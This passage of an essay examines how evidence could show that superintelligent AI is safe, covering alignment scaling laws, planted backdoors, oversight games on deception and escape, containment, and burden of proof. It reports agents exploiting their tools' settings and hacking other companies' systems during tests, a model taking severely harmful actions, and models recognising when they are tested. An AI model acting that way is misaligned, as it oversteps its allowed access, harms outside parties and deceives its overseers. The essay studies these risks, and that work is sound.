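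Other researchers look for trends across model sizes that they hope to extend, but these trends are inconsistent. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares small and large models from the same family on tasks where breaking a rule helps to meet a target. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model was unsafe in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one had been safe. It read its tools' source code, found settings it could exploit, and used them. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one had failed, and got worse in only 1.2%.

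Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, argues that researchers should measure each kind of fault separately. For a model of size N, let B be the effort needed to bring one fault below a fixed rate, and suppose that

B = a × Nᵅ

If the training budget grows in proportion to N, the fault takes up a shrinking share of that budget when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

The first measurement used published data on eight text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Their developers had trained them to resist deliberately misleading text. The computing needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). As a share of the computing used for original training, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. A curve fitted without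 the largest model predicted the computing that model needed to within the stated error. With a weaker training method, no model reached the target, so the exponent depends on the method as well as the fault.

For the second, Canale trained corrections into Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for stated preferences such as wanting power, but both exponents rose towards 1 among the larger models. The exponent for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) was 0.89, too close to 1 to classify.

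Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Trainers who knew the trigger could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples, but when they did not know it, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. This is the most relevant of the four results for superintelligence, because correcting a known fault may take relatively less effort as models grow, but that does not help with a fault nobody has found.

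Small models can also give a misleading trend when two kinds of fault grow at different rates. Suppose one takes 100 units of effort to fix in the smallest model and grows as N^0.5, where N is model size relative to the smallest, while the other takes 1 unit and grows as N^1.2. Over a hundredfold range of sizes, the total effort rises from 101 to about 1,250 units, which suggests an exponent of 0.55. Extending that trend over another hundredfold predicts about 15,500 units, but the true total is about 73,000 because the second fault now accounts for most of the effort. Canale proves that fits on small models are too optimistic for any such mixture, and makes no claim about the largest current systems.

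### Theory, and what interpretability could add

AI researchers have one well-tested regularity, which is that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing. Some of these trends span more than seven orders of magnitude. But Canale notes that nobody has a comparable law for alignment. Developers can predict the next model's error fairly well, but they are much less able to predict how it will behave when it has an opportunity to break the rules.

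Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might supply part of the missing theory. Engineers trusted the EBR-II reactor to shut itself down because they knew the mechanism, the expansion of hot metal. If researchers found the mechanism that makes a model refuse to harm people, they could check whether the next model has it too. They might also be able to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is hiding it, which behavioural tests alone cannot do.

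Canale's survey cites work showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request, and that removing about 3% of the parameters can destroy a model's safety training while leaving it almost as useful. Another study used lie detectors while training Llama models. When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. Deception fell reliably with model size only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and this trend was sensitive to changes in the kind of data.

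Researchers usually measure a fault detector's accuracy on faults they planted. Suppose it finds 80% of planted faults and then finds four natural ones. That suggests the model has about 4 / 0.8 = 5 natural faults, but if those are harder to find and the detector catches only 20% of them, the model has about 20. Training a model against the detector can lower the detection rate further by teaching the model to hide its faults.

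In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers question the companies' reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". Prevention usually starts with detection, but detection is not enough by itself. People had measured the flaw in Chernobyl's type of reactor before the accident, and the accident still happened. The more serious limit is that current interpretability describes only models that already exist. Bethe could calculate how hot air would behave before anyone had heated it. To do the same, interpretability researchers would need principles that predict a model's internals before it is built, and would have to test those predictions over several generations of models before anyone relied on them for a superintelligence.

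### Natural analogues, margins and containment

There is no natural superintelligence to study, so people looking for an analogue point to evolution, to the fate of animals that compete with humans, or to large companies, which can do things no individual can. The cosmic-ray argument worked because physicists could calculate the energy of a natural collision and compare it with that of a collision in a collider. No similar quantity measures how closely a company resembles a superintelligence, so each side of the debate can choose the analogue that suits it.

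Safety margins do not carry over to superintelligent systems. Tests measure how capable a model is, but nobody knows the score at which it could escape control. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. A cautious threshold is better than none, but a company that sets one still doesn't know how close its model is to being able to escape control.

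Containment looks more promising because engineers can seal a Mars rock without knowing what is in it. But an AI, unlike a rock, could look for gaps in its containment. It is also useful only if people act on its output, so complete isolation would defeat the purpose of building it. In July 2026, Democracy Now! reported OpenAI's disclosure that an experimental agent had hacked into other companies' systems during a supposedly controlled test. Better containment might have prevented this, but the incident shows that developers do not yet contain their models reliably, and a superintelligence would be better at finding gaps.

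In a July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute judged the companies' measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute has long campaigned for action against such risks, so its grades are not neutral, but the companies have not published an argument that would show their measures are adequate.

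### Track records and expert estimates

AI companies have released many models without a catastrophe, but they deliberately make each new model more capable, which weakens that record as evidence about the next one. The sky crane's first landing, by contrast, was good evidence about its second because engineers changed so little between them.

Evidence about a developer's organisation carries over to superintelligent systems better than evidence about its products, because its staff, habits and ways of handling mistakes stay much the same from one model to the next. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer's culture matters more as systems become more capable and opaque, since more then depends on the people around them. Some AI researchers have implied the opposite, that arguments about culture matter only for weak systems. Evidence about culture can show whether a company would notice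 a warning and stop, but not that a superintelligence is safe.

Expert estimates of the chance of losing control vary too widely to settle how likely it is. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who has treated loss of control as the default outcome, with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, who thinks the chance is negligible. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put it at 10–20%. The weapons designers who predicted nuclear yields learned from hundreds of tests how good their judgement was, but no one has had that kind of feedback on predictions of AI takeover.

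### Tegmark's proposed calculation

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed in 2025 that, before building a superintelligence, AI companies calculate the probability that they would lose control of it. He and his colleagues call this probability the "Compton constant", after a number Arthur Compton is said to have calculated before the first atomic test, a story they describe as apocryphal.

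Engels and colleagues took a first step towards such a number with four games in which a "Guard" model tries to supervise a "Houdini" model that is trying to deceive it or escape. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points stronger wins about ten times for every loss. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a Houdini whose general ability was 400 points above the starting Guard's.

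| Game | Chance that supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two models | 51.7% |
| Finding the impostor in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less reassuring than it looks, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain works only if every step does. With ten independent steps, it succeeds about 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable (0.99¹⁰), and about 35% of the time if each is 90% reliable. If a model that wrongly passes one check then supervises the next, the steps are not independent and the result could be worse.

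The inputs for a real calculation do not exist yet. The researchers told the Houdini models to deceive, so the games give no evidence on how often an AI would try to deceive. Pretending to escape in a story is also very different from escaping. Nobody knows how many points above people a superintelligence would be, or whether the fitted lines continue that far. Engels and colleagues say their games were relatively simple and more realistic ones should come next.

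Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also lacked measurements in 1946, but they found that the air would not burn even if they assumed the worst about each unknown. The same approach is not reassuring for AI, because if the worst case is an AI that always tries to escape, the chance of failure estimated from the games is between about 50% and 90%.

A company that did calculate the constant would also have to say how often it runs the risk. If every failure is permanent and independent, the chance of keeping control through k releases is (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 1% risk per release and four releases a year, the chance of losing control within ten years is

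1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

The calculation might still be worth attempting, for the same reason reactor risk assessments were. Few people trusted the final number Rasmussen's team produced, but listing the ways a reactor could fail gave valuable results. The oversight games already suggest a result of this kind. In debate, better judges improved supervision while better debaters gained little, whereas in the backdoor game the attackers gained more from greater ability. A developer can use this difference to choose a form of supervision without trusting any of the percentages.

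### One failure and many successes

A single failure in a weak system can refute a general claim about safety. If a developer claims that its training method always produces AIs that refuse to attack real organisations, one attack by such an AI disproves the claim. The Claude incidents would have disproved such a claim. The developer can retreat to a narrower claim, for example that the method works whenever the task has a permitted solution, but it then has to explain why a superintelligence would meet only tasks of that kind.

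Successes do not accumulate as evidence in the same way. A method might work for AIs of any ability, or it might work only until an AI can resist correction. Both hypotheses predict good behaviour in every test on an AI too weak to resist, so even a million good results do not change the relative odds of the two.

Good results do count against the idea that the method might break down at any generation. If an observer starts from ignorance and sees it survive n generations, the chance that it survives m more is

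(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After ten successful generations, the chance of ten more is 11/21, or about 52%. The formula treats the generations as interchangeable, so it doesn't address the concern that one of them will be different in kind.

A failure in a weak system removes the general argument that a method is safe, so anyone who still wants to rely on the method needs a new argument. To conclude that a superintelligence would fail too, we must also assume that the fault carries over to stronger models. Sometimes it doesn't. The larger Qwen3.6 model, for example, lacked the smaller one's fault in about one case in six.

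### Systems that model their testers

An AI that recognises a test can influence which of its behaviours the testers see, and running more tests of the same kind does not correct the resulting bias. Tests of pipes and asteroids do not have this problem. A pipe breaks at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching, and the asteroid Dimorphos could not change how it responded when NASA's DART spacecraft hit it.

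Among the older cases, the closest precedent for a hostile AI system is a deliberate attacker at a virus laboratory, who also studies the defences and waits for a good moment. Gryphon Scientific's analysts declined to estimate the probability of an attack and instead calculated how frequent attacks would have to be to matter. AI developers can similarly assume that a model is hostile and ask whether their safeguards would still hold. They then don't have to predict the model's intentions, but their argument depends entirely on containment and supervision, which are weakest against a superintelligence.

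Software also allows experiments that are impossible with people. Researchers can copy a model, restore it to an earlier point, change one part of its input and run it again thousands of times. Anthropic used this method to identify which clues affected Mythos 5's behaviour. These experiments are among the best evidence available about current models, but they become less reliable as models get better at detecting such changes.

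### The same standards for predictions of catastrophe

The prediction that superintelligence would be catastrophic is also a claim about an untested regime. Some of its premises can be checked against present evidence, although Barnett and colleagues complained that the prediction is unfalsifiable.

One premise is that AI will pass quickly from human level to far beyond it. *The Problem* supports this with the game of Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. This is evidence from a track record, which carries over only to similar cases. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play itself millions of times in a day. An AI can't practice running a company or a war that way. The Go result shows that a rapid jump is possible, but extending it to all intellectual work requires as large an assumption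 about transfer as the optimists make.

Another premise is that a misaligned AI would pursue its own goals consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' mistakes are. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, the error comes from bias, and if its answers scatter, the error comes from variance. They defined

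incoherence = variance / total error

Incoherence rose in Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

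This counts somewhat against the premise, but it calls for the same caution as a good safety result. The experiments mostly measured wrong answers to exam questions and failed coding tasks, which are a poor guide to what an AI would do with power. Some failures are also very consistent. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. An industrial accident involving a superintelligence could also still be a catastrophe.

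Argument error affects confident predictions on both sides. Suppose the argument for catastrophe gives a risk of 95%, there is a 30% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk is 5% if it is. The total is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%

If a safety argument gives a risk of one in a million, with the same 30% chance of being wrong and the same 5% risk if it is, the total risk is about 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Doubt about the arguments lowers the estimated risk when they point to near-certain catastrophe and raises it when they point to near-certain success, and both estimates remain far above any risk that regulators accepted in the older cases.

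### Who should bear the burden of proof

The older cases used different rules for deciding what happens when the evidence is insufficient.

| Case | Who has to show what | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| New American reactors | The applicant has to support each safety feature or test a prototype | No licence |
| Samples from Mars | Scientists have to sterilise them or complete tests for hazards | They stay contained |
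| Research on dangerous viruses (US, 2026) | Researchers have to show that the work falls outside the ban | No federal money |
| Particle colliders | Critics had to find a flaw in the physicists' safety reports | The experiment went ahead |
| Asteroids | Astronomers have to find an impact probability above 1% | Agencies keep watching |
| New AI models | The developer largely judges its own evidence | The developer can usually proceed |

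Most of the differences are explained by who would suffer from a mistake and whether waiting is safe. NASA risked its own project with the Webb telescope, but a leak of Martian organisms could harm people who never agreed to the mission. A rock can stay on Mars while people debate the risks, but an approaching asteroid gets closer in the meantime.

On the first count, superintelligence resembles the Mars samples. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, has also said that even a 1% chance of extinction is unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

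Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million. According to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, he presents this as the standard for reactors. Engels and colleagues cite an American limit for reactor core damage of one in 10,000 a year. That limit is 10,000 times looser, though a damaged core is a far smaller disaster. If losing control killed everyone, the expected death toll at Russell's limit would still be 80 a year, so his limit is not too strict by the test Kent applied to colliders.

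Testing also cannot show that a system meets Russell's requirement. By the rule of three, it would take 300 million years without a failure to show that the risk is below one in 100 million per year. A company could meet the requirement only with a theory as strong as the one that ruled out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere, and no such theory exists for superintelligent systems. In practice, the requirement amounts to a ban until someone finds one. Russell may well accept that, but the requirement should be argued for as a ban, as Adamala's group did when it argued against making mirror bacteria.

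Whether waiting is safe is harder to decide. The taxi passengers lose only five minutes, while a delay in AI might cost lives that better medicine would have saved. If a year's delay cost 10 million lives, it would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 1 in 800

even without counting future generations. But a delay by one company may lower the risk very little if its rivals carry on, and this is the best argument developers have against stopping alone. It supports an agreement that binds all of them more than it supports going ahead.

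The developer should bear most of the burden of proof, because it holds most of the evidence and imposes the risk on everyone else. Its critics should still say what evidence would satisfy them. For Mars samples, the European Science Foundation required the best available containment, with a numerical limit as a backstop, rather than demanding an impossible proof. A regulator could now apply a similar rule to AI models that people can still switch off, by requiring each developer to predict how its next model will behave and to stop if the prediction fails. This would not work for a system that nobody could switch off, because the developer would discover the failed prediction too late to act on it.
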